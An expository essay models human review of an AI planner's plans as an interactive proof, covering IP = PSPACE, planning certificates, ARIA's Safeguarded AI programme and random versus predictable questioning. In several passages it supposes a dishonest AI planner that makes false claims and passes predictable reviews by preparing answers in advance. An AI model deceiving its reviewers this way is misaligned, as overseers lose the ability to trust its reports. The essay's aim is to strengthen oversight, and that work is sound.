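# Interactive proofs versus static certificates as a model of plan review

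## Plan review described as a prover and a verifier

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem, or to check somebody else's solution. An interactive proof, one of its central notions, is a procedure in which a party with little computing power tests a claim by questioning a party with a great deal of it, whom the weaker party does not trust. The more familiar kind of proof is a text: one person writes it, another reads it, and the reader either finds every step in order or doesn't. Around 1990 complexity theorists discovered that a weak checker who asks questions, some of them random, can verify a much larger range of claims than the same checker can verify by reading. (Strictly, this depends on conjectures that nearly everyone in the field believes and nobody has proved.)

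A person who reviews a plan from an AI system is in a similar position. The system may have weighed many more possibilities than the person could check, the person has no special reason to trust its claims, and the person must approve the plan or send it back. Modelling the review as an interactive proof makes some questions about it exact, but requires assumptions that a real review may not meet.

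### A plan with eight scenarios

Suppose an AI system plans a small construction job that needs a city permit and a load of steel. The plan orders the steel from both supplier A and supplier B, since either delivery is enough. The plan fails if both suppliers deliver late or if the city refuses the permit.

The plan depends on whether supplier A is late (*a*), whether supplier B is late (*b*) and whether the city refuses the permit (*c*), which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 scenarios. It fails exactly when (*a* and *b*) or *c*. If the city refuses the permit, the plan fails in all four scenarios. If the city grants it, the plan fails only in the one scenario where both suppliers are late. So the plan fails in five scenarios and works in three.

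A planner could make several claims about this plan. "It works if everyone delivers on time and the city grants the permit" is true and quick to check. "It works in every scenario" is false, and one scenario where the plan fails is enough to refute it. "It fails in exactly five of the eight scenarios" is true, but no single scenario is enough to show it.

With eight scenarios none of this matters much, because a reviewer can check them all. But each further uncertainty doubles the number of scenarios. Thirty uncertainties give over a billion, and a reviewer checking one per second without stopping would need about 34 years.

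### The two parties and the two guarantees

The prover makes a claim, and the verifier decides whether to accept it. *Probabilistic Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2007) bases this arrangement on distrust, since a verifier who trusted the prover would need no proof. The theory sets no limit on the prover's computing power but limits the verifier to a number of steps that is polynomial in the length of the claim. For a claim of *n* symbols, the verifier's work may grow like *n*² or *n*³, but it may not double with every added symbol.

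The verifier can get its evidence in two ways. A static certificate is a fixed text that the prover writes in advance and the verifier checks alone. In an interactive proof, the verifier asks the prover a series of questions, some chosen at random, and then accepts or rejects. Each question and its answer form a round. Goldreich compares an interactive proof to questioning a witness in court, whose account counts as established once it withstands cross-examination.

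| Plan review | Proof system |
|---|---|
| AI planner | Prover |
| Human reviewer, perhaps with software | Verifier |
| Precise statement about the plan ("it fails in exactly five scenarios") | Claim |
| Written justification | Static certificate |
| Follow-up question and its answer | Round |
| Approval | Acceptance |
| Sending the plan back | Rejection |

What the verifier accepts is a claim about the plan, so approval matches acceptance only where the reviewer's decision hangs on that claim.

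A procedure of this kind needs two guarantees to count as a proof. Completeness means that if the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier with high probability. Soundness means that if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier except with small probability, whatever answers it gives. The textbook draft *Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) uses the customary thresholds, under which the verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least 2/3 and a false one with probability at most 1/3. In the construction job, where exactly five scenarios fail, the verifier would accept an honest planner's claim of "exactly five failing scenarios" at least two times in three, and a claim of "exactly four" at most one time in three, however the planner answers.

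The reviewer can quickly shrink the one-in-three chance of error by running the procedure several times with fresh random questions and going with the majority result. If the error is exactly 1/3 per run, the reviewer accepts a false claim about 26% of the time with 3 runs, about 12% with 11, less than 1% with 51, and around 0.03% with 101. Remembering earlier runs doesn't help the planner, because the 1/3 bound covers every strategy, including those that use information from earlier runs.

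In many interactive proofs, an honest prover with a true claim always succeeds, so the verifier can reject after one failed run. Goldreich defines soundness for this form with an error of at most 1/2, so *k* runs reduce it to at most 1/2^*k*. A false claim has less than one chance in a thousand of passing ten runs, and less than one in a million of passing twenty.

The probability of accepting a false claim is taken over the verifier's own random choices, with the claim fixed. It differs from the probability that an accepted claim is false. Suppose nine out of ten of a planner's claims are false, and a reviewer runs the procedure once per claim, accepting false claims with probability 1/3 and true claims with probability 2/3. About 82% of the claims the reviewer accepts will be false. Repetition also fixes this, but the reviewer needs more of it when the planner is mostly dishonest.

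According to Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, the verifier also need not trust the prover or know its program, and has to trust only the randomness of its own coin tosses. This property would be attractive for plan review because a reviewer could rely on the result without understanding how the AI system works inside.

The same authors point out that the definition requires an honest prover to be able to get true claims accepted, but does not require anyone to be able to convince the verifier that a false claim is false. Acceptance is therefore strong evidence for a claim, but rejection is weaker evidence against it, because a planner that answers badly can fail to get a true claim accepted.

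### Classes of problem, with a plan for each

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the resources needed to solve or to check them. Five classes matter here.

- P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, without help. For example: given one named scenario, does the plan work in it?
- NP is the class of problems whose true "yes" answers have a short certificate that a verifier can check quickly. For example: is there an assignment of crews to tasks that meets every deadline? (The certificate is the assignment.)
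- coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have such a certificate. For example: does the plan work in every scenario? (One bad scenario proves "no".)
- PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and any amount of time, including who wins a game of bounded length. For example: can a project manager who responds to each setback as it comes still finish on time, whatever goes wrong next?
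- IP is the class of problems that have an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier. The coNP example belongs here as well: a reviewer can become convinced, by asking questions, that a plan works in every scenario.

The third of these classes causes trouble for a reviewer who only reads. A bad scenario is a short proof that a plan can fail. Some plans also have a short proof that no bad scenario exists, but nobody knows of such proofs for coNP problems in general, and most complexity theorists believe that they do not always exist (the conjecture that NP and coNP differ).

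László Babai, one of the inventors of interactive proofs, turned this into a fable in his 1990 essay *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*. King Arthur orders the magician Merlin, who is infinitely intelligent but never trusted, to marry 150 knights to 150 ladies so that every couple likes each other. Merlin sees at once that this is impossible. His first proof goes through every possible pairing, about 10^263 of them, and doesn't fit in the throne room. The mathematician Dénes Kőnig then teaches him to look for a group of knights who together love too few ladies. Merlin finds 79 knights who love only 78 ladies between them, which Arthur can check quickly. Next Arthur asks for a seating at the Round Table in which no knight sits beside an enemy. Merlin sees that this is impossible too, but he has no short proof, and he goes to prison.

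The counting claim about the construction job, "it fails in exactly five scenarios", is at least as hard to check as the coNP kind, since "it works in every scenario" is the same kind of claim with a count of zero. It is still in PSPACE, because a computer can check the scenarios one at a time and keep only a running total.

### From the classroom to IP = PSPACE

Two groups independently proposed interactive proofs in the mid-1980s. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) contrasted proofs that can be written in a book with proofs that can be explained in class. They argued that a lecturer has the easier job because the audience can ask questions at the crucial points, while a book's author has to answer every possible question in advance. Their main interest was cryptographic, and they wanted to measure how much a proof reveals beyond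 the fact that the claim is true.

Babai published his own version in the same year, with Arthur as verifier and Merlin as prover. Merlin sees all of Arthur's coin tosses, whereas the verifier in the other version may keep them secret. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser soon proved that the two versions can verify the same problems. The 1993 Gödel Prize went jointly to the paper by Goldwasser and her co-authors and to one by Babai and Shlomo Moran, for introducing interactive proofs.

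For several years, the general feeling, as Arora and Barak describe it, was that interactive proofs went only slightly beyond NP. Babai himself thought it plausible that they could not handle coNP, the class that contains the every-scenario question.

That view proved wrong within weeks. On 27 November 1989 Noam Nisan e-mailed a few friends that he had an interactive proof for the permanent, a quantity that is computed from a square table of numbers and can encode the answer to a counting question. His proof needed several provers who could not talk to one another. By 11 December Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow and Howard Karloff, working in Chicago, had turned it into a proof with a single prover, and two days later they announced it by e-mail with Nisan as co-author. In Babai's fable, Merlin receives the announcement and writes to Arthur the same evening, offering to convince him that no seating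 exists, with a chance of error of 2^−1000.

Lund, Fortnow and colleagues proved in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (1990) that every problem in the polynomial-time hierarchy has an interactive proof. The hierarchy contains NP, coNP and the problems that combine a fixed number of alternating "there is" and "for every" conditions. For example, "Is there a choice of suppliers such that, for every pattern of delays, the job finishes on time?" combines two. In *IP=PSPACE (interactive proof=polynomial space)* (1990), Adi Shamir removed the restriction to a fixed number. He proved that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which the field still regards as the definitive result on how much a fast verifier can learn from questioning one prover.

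By questioning one untrusted prover of unlimited power, a verifier with limited time and a source of random numbers can check exactly those claims that a computer could settle by itself with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. An idealised reviewer of this kind could check that a plan with three hundred uncertainties works in every scenario, how many scenarios make it fail, or that a manager can always recover from the next setback. Each check would take a number of steps polynomial in the length of the claim. The method rewrites the claim's logical formula as a polynomial, so that the reviewer can ask for its value at inputs other than 0 and 1.

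The theorem also limits what questioning can achieve. For any fast verifier, a computer with modest memory can work out the best possible prover's answers and its chance of success, so no amount of questioning takes the verifier beyond PSPACE. A brief conversation probably can't reach that limit. Babai reports a result by Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos that a fixed number of rounds, the same for small and large claims, is not enough even for coNP unless the polynomial-time hierarchy collapses, which few complexity theorists expect. In the known protocols, the number of rounds grows with the number of uncertainties. The advantage of questioning over written certificates is also still a conjecture, though a very well supported one. If NP equals PSPACE, every claim that a reviewer could check by questioning also has a short certificate.

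### Assumptions behind the theorem

The theorem is about an idealised verifier and an idealised claim. Carried over to plan review, its conditions are these:

- The reviewer chooses some questions at random, and the planner cannot foresee them.
- The planner states its claim formally, and the claim covers what the reviewer cares about.
- The facts that decide whether the plan works fit in a formula that the reviewer can evaluate, with no appeal to somebody's judgment or to an outside database.
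- The reviewer makes no mistakes in checking the answers and has time for every round.
- When the claim is true, the planner can work out the correct answers and give them in the form that the questions require.

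## What a reviewer can establish from a fixed written justification

Some claims about a plan have short written proofs, which a reviewer can check without asking the planner any questions. For other claims, no short proof is known. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that studies how programs find sequences of actions, have classified many kinds of claim this way. They usually describe a task by listing conditions that are either true or false ("the steel is on site"), actions that require some conditions and change others, a starting state and a goal. A task with 30 conditions has over a billion possible states, although its description may fit on a page.

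### Following the steps

The easiest claim to check is that a plan's steps reach the goal, as long as every action's outcome is certain. The reviewer starts from the initial state, confirms that each action's required conditions hold, applies its changes, and checks that the goal holds at the end. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) observe in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that a plan is usually short and serves as its own certificate, but that the complex rules of the standard planning languages make it hard to check by eye. People therefore use programs called plan validators, and researchers have proved some of these programs correct.

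The check takes one move per step of the plan, and a plan can have a great many steps. Suppose a control panel has 30 switches, all off, and an operator has to get them all on. The operator can turn a switch on only when every switch to its right is on, and doing so turns all of those off. Only one move is available at a time, and it adds one to the binary number the switches represent, so the operator needs 1,073,741,823 moves.

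Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that, for tasks described in this way, deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. A computer needs only modest memory for this because it can search by halving. To find out whether a plan of at most *N* steps leads from one state to another, it tries every possible halfway state and checks each half in the same way. For the panel, the halving goes 30 levels deep, so the computer stores only about 30 states at a time, though it may run for a very long time. If actions can make conditions true but never false, the problem is in NP. Each useful step then adds at least one condition, so a task with 30 conditions needs at most 30 steps, and the plan is again a short certificate.

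A few words can also describe a very long plan. "Turn on the rightmost switch that is off, until all are on" fits on one line but takes over a billion moves. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* that deciding whether a plan with loops reaches its goal is PSPACE-complete, even when no action involves chance. So a reviewer can have the whole plan, know every rule of the task, and still have no quick general method for telling whether the plan works. The panel plan does have a short argument that it works. Read as a binary number, the row of switches goes up by one with each move, so it must eventually reach all on. Anyone can check that against the rules in a minute. Most theorists expect that some looping plans have no such argument short enough to write down.

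### Claims about scenarios

When outcomes are uncertain, a single scenario in which a plan fails is still enough to prove that it can fail. To confirm the coNP claim that the plan never fails, the reviewer needs an argument that covers every scenario.

Plans that leave the order of some steps open raise the same difficulty. Littman and his co-authors give the example of building a sand castle. Digging a moat succeeds half the time, and building the castle succeeds half the time with a moat and a quarter of the time without one. One of their plans has three digs and two attempts at the castle, with at least two digs before each attempt. The plan permits only two orders, which succeed with probability 0.65625 and 0.671875. The claim "better than 0.66 in any permitted order" is therefore false, and a reviewer can show this by pointing to the worse order. A reviewer could try both orders here,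 but ten steps with no constraints can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Littman and his co-authors proved that deciding such claims is coNP-complete when the task description lists every state.

A reviewer can refute the counting claim "the plan fails in at most *k* scenarios" by listing *k* + 1 scenarios in which it fails. When *k* is large, even this refutation is too long to write. For a plan with 30 yes-or-no uncertainties, refuting "it fails in at most half of the scenarios" this way takes a list of 536,870,913 scenarios.

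Questions of this type belong to PP, the class of problems that ask whether more than half of all cases pass a quick test. According to Littman and colleagues, deciding whether a loop-free plan with chance events beats a given success probability is PP-complete when the task has a compact description. Their hardness proof uses a plan with one action, which sets each variable in a logical formula by a coin flip and succeeds if the formula is true. The plan therefore succeeds more than half the time exactly when most assignments satisfy the formula. With fair coins for the two suppliers and the permit, the construction plan succeeds with probability 3/8.

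Handing over the plan doesn't get around this, because the reviewer still has to work out the plan's probability of success. This is easy for the sand castle, which has only four states. Two digs leave a moat with probability 3/4, and the plan "dig, dig, build" succeeds with probability 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375. Given a table of all the states, a reviewer can quickly evaluate any plan that fixes the order of its steps. But a one-page description with 30 conditions stands for a table with a billion rows.

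### Opponents, setbacks and impossible goals

The claim "it succeeds whatever an opponent does" is harder still to certify. The obvious certificate is a complete strategy, with a reply to every sequence of moves. If the opponent moves 30 times and has two options each time, there are over a billion sequences. This is a PSPACE claim. Littman and colleagues list a closely related problem in which chance replaces the opponent. Deciding whether a plan that may react to every outcome can beat a given success probability within a polynomial number of steps is also PSPACE-complete. Without the limit on steps, the problem is complete for EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE and is probably larger, in which case questioning a single prover could not settle all such claims either.

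A planner may also claim that a goal cannot be reached ("nobody can do this without closing the road") or that no plan is cheaper than the one proposed. Wang and Abdulaziz note that for most planning languages of interest, certificates for such claims can be exponentially long in the worst case, unless NP equals PSPACE.

| Claim | Short certificate | Class |
|---|---|---|
| These listed steps reach the goal | The steps | P |
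| The plan can fail | One bad scenario | NP-complete |
| The plan never fails | None known in general | coNP-complete |
| The plan fails in at most *k* scenarios | None known in general | PP-complete |
| The plan "repeat until done" reaches the goal | None known in general | PSPACE-complete |
| A manager or player can always respond in time | None known in general | PSPACE-complete |
| No plan reaches the goal | None known in general | PSPACE-complete |

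If NP and coNP differ, every "none known" in the table becomes "none exists", but their difference is still a conjecture. Bylander notes in a footnote that even P and PSPACE have not been proved different. If those two were equal, a reviewer with a computer could settle all of these claims in polynomial time without the planner's help. Only the EXP-complete problems have been proved to have no polynomial-time method.

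The classes also describe the worst case, and a planner can sometimes build a plan around a short proof that it never fails.

### Summaries

A planner could write, "I checked all 1,073,741,824 scenarios and the plan works in every one." Even if this sentence is true, it is not a certificate, because a planner whose plan fails could write it too. A reviewer who accepts it will therefore accept false claims along with true ones. A text counts as a certificate only if the reader has a check that at least one text passes when the claim is true and no text passes when the claim is false.

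Much of what planners write is part certificate and part summary. If a table gives worked figures for the twenty worst scenarios, a reviewer who redoes the arithmetic can establish that the plan survives those twenty. For everything else, including whether those twenty are the worst, the table is only a summary. Whether a text is a certificate also depends on what the reader does with it. A formal proof of several million lines is a certificate for a reviewer who runs a proof checker on it, but otherwise it is only a claim that a proof exists.

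According to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), certificates that a task is unsolvable do too little to help people understand why. A reviewer convinced by a valid certificate may therefore still not know which requirement to relax to make the task possible.

### Certifying algorithms and unsolvability certificates

Some software already uses certifying algorithms, which return each answer with a certificate, meaning evidence that a person or a much simpler program can check. Suppose a site manager wants to split jobs into two shifts so that no two conflicting jobs share a shift. The algorithm returns the split if there is one. If there isn't, it returns a ring with an odd number of jobs in which each job conflicts with the next. In a ring of five, the shifts would have to alternate day, night, day, night, day, which puts the fifth job on the same shift as the first, even though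 they conflict. The manager can check either answer by hand without trusting the program. The evidence covers only this list of jobs, and it can't be relied on if the list omits a conflict.

In *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017) extended a planning program to produce a certificate when it concludes that no plan exists, and wrote a separate tool to validate the certificates. In their experiments, the overhead of producing certificates was tolerable and checking them was feasible in practice.

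A certificate that no plan exists typically describes a set of states that contains the starting state, that no action can leave, and that does not include the goal. Suppose a crane has to get from the north bank of a river to the south bank. It can cross the bridge only after a crew has reinforced it, and the crew can reinforce the bridge only when the crane is already on the south bank. The certificate is the sentence "the crane is on the north bank and nobody has reinforced the bridge". This is true at the start. While it is true, the crane can't cross, the crew can't reinforce the bridge, and no other action moves the crane or reinforces the bridge. So it stays true, and the crane never reaches the south bank. With 30 more yes-or-no conditions, the task has over four billion states, but the reviewer still only has to check one sentence against each action.

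*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) applies the same idea to cost. Its certificates use a sentence about both the state and the amount spent so far to prove that no plan costs less than a given bound. A planner that proposes a £90,000 plan could use such a certificate to prove that the listed actions allow no cheaper plan.

A planner may have to translate a task before it can produce a certificate. Wang and Abdulaziz treat tasks in which actions take time and overlap. They translate the task into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. A fast, unverified program then searches the automata, and a verified checker tests its certificate. The certificate concerns the automata, so it settles the original task only if the translation is faithful. Wang and Abdulaziz therefore proved their translation correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and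 checking mathematical proofs. Bugs in the search program can't get a false "no plan exists" past the checker.

Planning is undecidable in general for hybrid systems, which mix discrete steps with continuous change (a tank that fills while a crew works). This means no program can always tell whether a plan exists. So no certificate format can cover every impossible task, at least where a program can check plans. If one could, a program could decide any task by searching through all possible plans and certificates until it found a valid one.

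### Proof certificates in the Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a research programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), aims to have AI systems produce the proofs. The May 2026 version of the programme's thesis, Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, defines certificates as the evidence that a system meets its specification. AI does the difficult work of finding a certificate, and a small trusted program checks it. Her standard example is the Lyapunov function, which gives every state of a system a number that falls as the system moves towards rest. Much like the binary number on the switch panel, it proves where the process must end without anyone following each move. When such a function is too hard to write by hand, engineers can train a neural network to play the same role, and checking the network takes far less work than finding it.

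The programme began in 2024, and its original thesis aimed for a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that can verify its outputs. Ammann now considers a timely international consensus less likely, and the programme has moved £18 million set aside for machine learning into tools for modelling and proof. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists the machine-learning strand as cancelled and gives the programme's total backing as £59 million. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

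Its first application is cybersecurity. ARIA is inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team will attack each finished system. Ammann also lists construction scheduling as a possible domain and describes planning tools whose recommendations come with guarantees relative to a formal model. As of 2026 those are ambitions, and the working examples come from software. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, relaying an Ars Technica report, describes a four-week project in which AI agents proved security properties for parts of the Signal messaging protocol. When given older versions with known flaws, the system identified the flaws and could not complete the proof. DeepMind is publishing the specification and the proof for others to use.

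### What fixed text is good for, and how long it can get

DeepMind can publish its proof as a fixed text, which anyone can check without DeepMind's help and check again in ten years with different software. A written certificate in plan review has the same advantages. A reviewer who finds something odd on page 40 can go back to page 3, and an auditor can later examine exactly the evidence that the reviewer had. No certificate for a false claim passes a correct check, whereas repeated questioning reduces the probability of accepting a false claim but does not eliminate it.

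A record of questions and answers is less useful to a third party than a fixed proof, because the third party has to trust that the reviewer chose the questions at random. A planner and a friendly reviewer could have agreed on them beforehand. Fixed proofs have a milder version of this problem. Ammann notes that a regulator who receives a proof from a vendor needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question.

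The other difficulty is length. "Short", in complexity theory, means polynomial in the length of the claim, and people read slowly. Take a claim of 300 symbols and a reader who manages 250 words a minute. A certificate of *n*² symbols has 90,000 of them and takes about an hour to read. At *n*³ it has 27 million and takes 300 hours. At *n*⁴ it has 8.1 billion, or about 43 years of forty-hour weeks. All three are short in the technical sense, and a real plan runs to far more than 300 symbols. (Some written proofs let the reader sample a few random places, or use cryptography to stay brief, but these rest on further conditions.)

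A program that reads a million symbols a second would finish the longest of the three in two and a quarter hours. The reviewer would then have to trust the program, and still read the claim it checked and the actions it assumed. For small plans, the theory instead overstates the difficulty of review. A list of every scenario grows exponentially with the number of uncertainties, but a plan with ten uncertainties has only 1,024 scenarios, which a patient reviewer could read in an afternoon.

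## Why questions help only when the planner cannot predict them

A reviewer who can't get a short certificate can ask questions instead. If they follow a fixed procedure, the first question is always the same, and the answers so far determine each later one. For example, "Does the plan need a permit?" leads to "When does the city decide?" if the answer is yes, and to a question about suppliers if it is no. Twenty yes-or-no answers allow 1,048,576 different conversations, so the procedure looks far more flexible than a written text. It doesn't let the reviewer check any more claims than a short certificate would, although Rao (2012), in *Lecture 8 Interactive Proofs*, remarks that fitting questions to earlier answers should presumably do so.

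### The planner can write the conversation in advance

Arora and Barak prove that interactive proofs with a deterministic verifier, one that tosses no coins, cover exactly the problems in NP. Every problem in NP has such a proof, because a certificate is a conversation in which only the planner speaks. Showing that no other problems do takes three steps.

1. Suppose the claim is true. Then some sequence of answers leads the reviewer to accept. The planner works out that whole conversation beforehand, including the reviewer's questions, and writes it down.
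2. The reviewer checks the transcript alone. They confirm that the procedure starts with the first question on the page, that the first answer leads to the second question, and so on until the procedure accepts. This takes about as much work as the live conversation.
3. Suppose the claim is false but some transcript passes the check anyway. A planner could then take that transcript into a live interview and read out the answers. The procedure would produce exactly the questions on the page, and the reviewer would accept a false claim. Soundness rules this out, so no such transcript exists.

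The transcript is therefore a short certificate, and the planner has to write out only one of the million possible conversations. So no fixed procedure of reasonable length can establish "the plan never fails" for plans in general, unless NP equals coNP. Goldreich concludes that interacting with a party whose moves are easy to predict is pointless.

Keeping the questions secret is not a reliable substitute for choosing them at random. A secret question may work as well as a random one the first time, if the planner doesn't know it. But soundness has to hold against every strategy, even if the planner learned the questions from earlier reviews or guessed them, and nobody can calculate the probability of that.

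Predictable questions can still save a person a lot of time. Suppose a planner prepares answers to 200 likely questions at 150 words each. Reading them all takes two hours at 250 words a minute, while a reviewer who asks five of the questions hears the answers in a few minutes. The theory doesn't count this difference because both times are polynomial. The saving is real if the planner is honest and the reviewer wants to understand the plan. But if a dishonest planner knows which five questions are coming, the review provides no check at all on the other 195 answers.

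### Some risk of error is necessary

Goldreich proves that the procedure also reduces to NP if the reviewer tosses coins but never accepts a false claim. Then no sequence of tosses can lead the reviewer to accept a false claim, whatever the planner answers. The planner can therefore choose a sequence that leads to acceptance and write it down with the conversation, and the reviewer checks this text as before. Such a text exists for exactly the true claims.

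According to Arora and Barak, requiring that an honest prover always gets a true claim accepted leaves the class IP unchanged. So a reviewer can insist that true claims never fail, but must tolerate some chance that a false one passes.

Babai and Moran (1988) describe a randomised test for whether a 300-digit number is prime. If the number is not prime, each run has more than an even chance of showing this, so the chance that 1,000 independent runs all miss it is below 2^−1000. They point out that this is much less than the chance of cosmic rays changing critical bits in the computer.

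### Tasting colas and comparing schedules

Arora and Barak illustrate what randomness adds with the example of Marla, who claims that she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. While her back is turned, Arthur pours one into each of two unmarked cups, choosing at random which goes on the left. She then tastes both and says which is which. If she can't tell them apart, she is right half the time, so when they repeat the test 50 times, the chance that she guesses correctly every time is about one in 1.1 quadrillion. Arthur doesn't need to taste anything himself, but he does need to choose at random, because Marla could pass without tasting if he always put the Coke on the left.

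The same idea works on a mathematical claim. Suppose a reviewer rejected a construction schedule last month because of its pattern of conflicts between jobs. The planner submits a new schedule with every job renamed, and claims that the pattern of conflicts is different too. Each schedule can be drawn as a graph, a network with a dot for every job and a line between any two jobs that conflict. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the dots turns one into the other.

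If the two networks are the same, a list of matching names proves it. If they are different, nobody knows a short certificate that works in general. With six jobs there are 720 ways to match the names, and a reviewer could try them all. With 20 jobs there are about 2.4 × 10^18. (In 2015 Babai announced an algorithm that settles such questions in far less than exponential time, so they are probably much easier than the hardest coNP problems.)

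In the interactive proof, the reviewer secretly flips a coin to pick one of the two networks, renames its jobs at random, shows the planner the result, and asks which network it came from. If the networks differ in more than their job names, the result matches only one of them, and a sufficiently powerful planner always answers correctly. Otherwise, either network is equally likely to have produced the result, so no amount of computing power lets the planner answer correctly more than half the time. A false claim that the networks differ therefore passes 10 repetitions with probability 1/1,024.

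Suppose six jobs form a ring in the first network, with each job in conflict with the next. In the second network they form two separate groups of three, and all the jobs within a group conflict. Both networks have six conflicts, and every job conflicts with exactly two others. The planner can still tell which network a renamed copy came from by checking whether any three jobs all conflict with one another. That feature would also serve as a written certificate here, so the test is useful only on larger networks where nobody can identify such a feature.

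### Coins the planner may see

In this test the reviewer has to hide the coin, since a planner that saw it land could report the result. In general, though, good questions do not need a secret, as Goldwasser and Sipser showed by comparing the two versions of interactive proof. As Babai and Moran state the result, any proof with private coins can be converted into one with public coins that uses two more messages.

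Arora and Barak show how this works for the two schedules by turning the claim into one about the size of a set, which contains every renamed copy of either schedule's network. If there are six jobs and neither network has any symmetry, the set has 1,440 members when the networks differ and 720 when they are the same. (Symmetric networks need a slightly different count.) The planner now has to show that the set has the larger size.

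The reviewer picks a random rule that sorts all possible networks into 4,096 bins, picks a random bin, and announces both. The planner must then produce a network from the collection that falls into that bin, along with the renaming that proves it belongs to the collection. If the collection has 720 networks, they occupy at most 720 bins, so the planner succeeds at most 17.6% of the time. If it has 1,440, the planner succeeds at least 29% of the time, given a suitable family of sorting rules. About 300 repetitions distinguish the two cases with roughly a 1% chance of error either way.

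The planner sees the rule and the bin, but this doesn't help it, because it can't change which bins are empty. It must not see them before it makes its claim, or it could look for a false claim that happens to pass. Goldreich sums up the general result by saying that asking random questions is as powerful as asking clever ones. This is encouraging for plan review, because the reviewer doesn't need to be cunning or keep secrets. They can choose questions at random in the open, as long as they do so after the planner makes its claim.

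A public coin makes more work for an honest planner. In the hidden-coin test it had to recognise one picture, but in the public version it has to search up to 1,440 networks for one that lands in the right bin. With 20 jobs, there could be almost 5 × 10^18 networks to search. *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation* notes that Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion increases the honest prover's running time by more than any polynomial factor. A real AI system has limited computing power, so a hidden coin may still be the practical choice.

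### Limits on short interrogations

Most reviews are short. A manager might ask ten questions and get ten brief answers. Complexity theorists have studied what such conversations can achieve.

Babai and Moran count a question and its answer as two messages. Their Collapse Theorem implies that, with public coins, protocols with any larger fixed number of messages can verify exactly the same problems as protocols with two, in which the verifier sends one batch of random questions and the prover sends one reply. Goldwasser and Sipser's result extends this to private coins. Babai and Moran's Speedup Theorem halves the number of messages even when that number grows with the length of the claim.

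The proofs depend on reversing the order of the conversation. Suppose the planner makes a 100-bit statement and the reviewer then applies a random test. If the claim is false, any statement passes the test at most half the time. In the reversed order, the reviewer first announces 110 independent random tests, and the planner has to find one statement that passes them all. If the claim is false, a particular statement does so with probability at most 2^−110. There are 2^100 possible statements, so the chance that any of them passes is at most 2^−10, or 1/1,024. Seeing the tests first therefore rarely lets the planner cheat, because there are ten more tests than bits in its statement.

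Halving the number of messages makes them longer, and Goldreich notes that it may also square the verifier's work. Getting from 100 messages to two takes six halvings, so if each one squares the work, a check of *n* steps becomes one of *n*^64 steps. That is still polynomial, but no reviewer could do it.

Babai and Moran also use the Collapse Theorem to give a short proof of Boppana, Håstad and Zachos's result that if every coNP claim had an interactive proof with a fixed number of messages, the polynomial-time hierarchy would collapse to its second level. An example is the claim "there is a choice of suppliers such that the plan works for every pattern of delays". The planner names the suppliers in one message, which leaves a coNP claim. If coNP had two-message proofs, one random question and one reply would be enough to check that claim. The Collapse Theorem reduces these three messages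 to two, so every claim of the form "there is a choice that works in every case" would have a two-message proof. It was already known that any claim with such a proof can also be written in the form "for every case there is a response". The two forms would then be interchangeable, and the whole hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

Letting the number of rounds grow slowly with the length of the claim probably doesn't help either. According to *Polylogarithmic-round Interactive Proofs for coNP Collapses the Exponential Hierarchy* (Selman and Sengupta, 2004), if a number of rounds polynomial in the logarithm of that length were enough for all of coNP, the exponential hierarchy, a larger relative of the polynomial-time hierarchy, would collapse to its third level. *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover* (Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson, 2002) shows that, under a plausible assumption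 about counting problems, substantially more rounds do verify more claims, up to about *n*/log *n* messages for a claim of length *n*.

Brief answers also limit how much questions can help. Goldreich and Håstad (1997), in *On the Complexity of Interactive Proof with Bounded Communication*, proved that if the whole conversation takes *c* bits, a randomised computer can settle the claim without the planner in time 2^O(*c*) times a polynomial. The computer goes through the possible conversations, uses sampling to estimate how likely the reviewer is to ask each question, and picks the planner's best answer at each point. It then checks whether these answers would get the claim accepted. With 20 bits there are only about a million conversations, so the reviewer could in principle have done without the planner.

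When only the planner's answers have to be short, a similar bound holds for public coins, with *c* log *c* in place of *c*. For private coins, Goldreich and Håstad proved only a weaker bound, in which the computer can also get answers to NP questions. They had good reason not to expect more, because the planner sends only a single bit in the hidden-coin test. A one-word answer can be strong evidence, but only if the question hides something that the planner cannot recover unless its claim is true.

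Goldreich and colleagues asked whether short answers could replace ordinary certificates for NP claims such as "some assignment of crews meets every deadline". If the planner could always prove such claims, when true, with a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of their length, then every impossible set of deadlines would have a short certificate of impossibility, and NP would equal coNP. They show that the polynomial-time hierarchy collapses instead if the proof may sometimes fail for a true claim and the number of messages is fixed. So for claims like this the planner probably can't do much better than write out the assignment. These limits assume that a cheating planner has unlimited computing power. Cryptography allows much shorter answers from a planner that can't break it.

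### Reviewers as a source of random questions

This assumes that the reviewer's coins are fair, but people are bad at making random choices. In psychology experiments, people asked to make up a sequence of heads and tails tend to switch too often and avoid long runs. A hundred tosses of a fair coin contain a run of six or more identical results about 80% of the time, while invented sequences seldom do. Anyone who knows this habit can guess a person's next choice correctly more than half the time.

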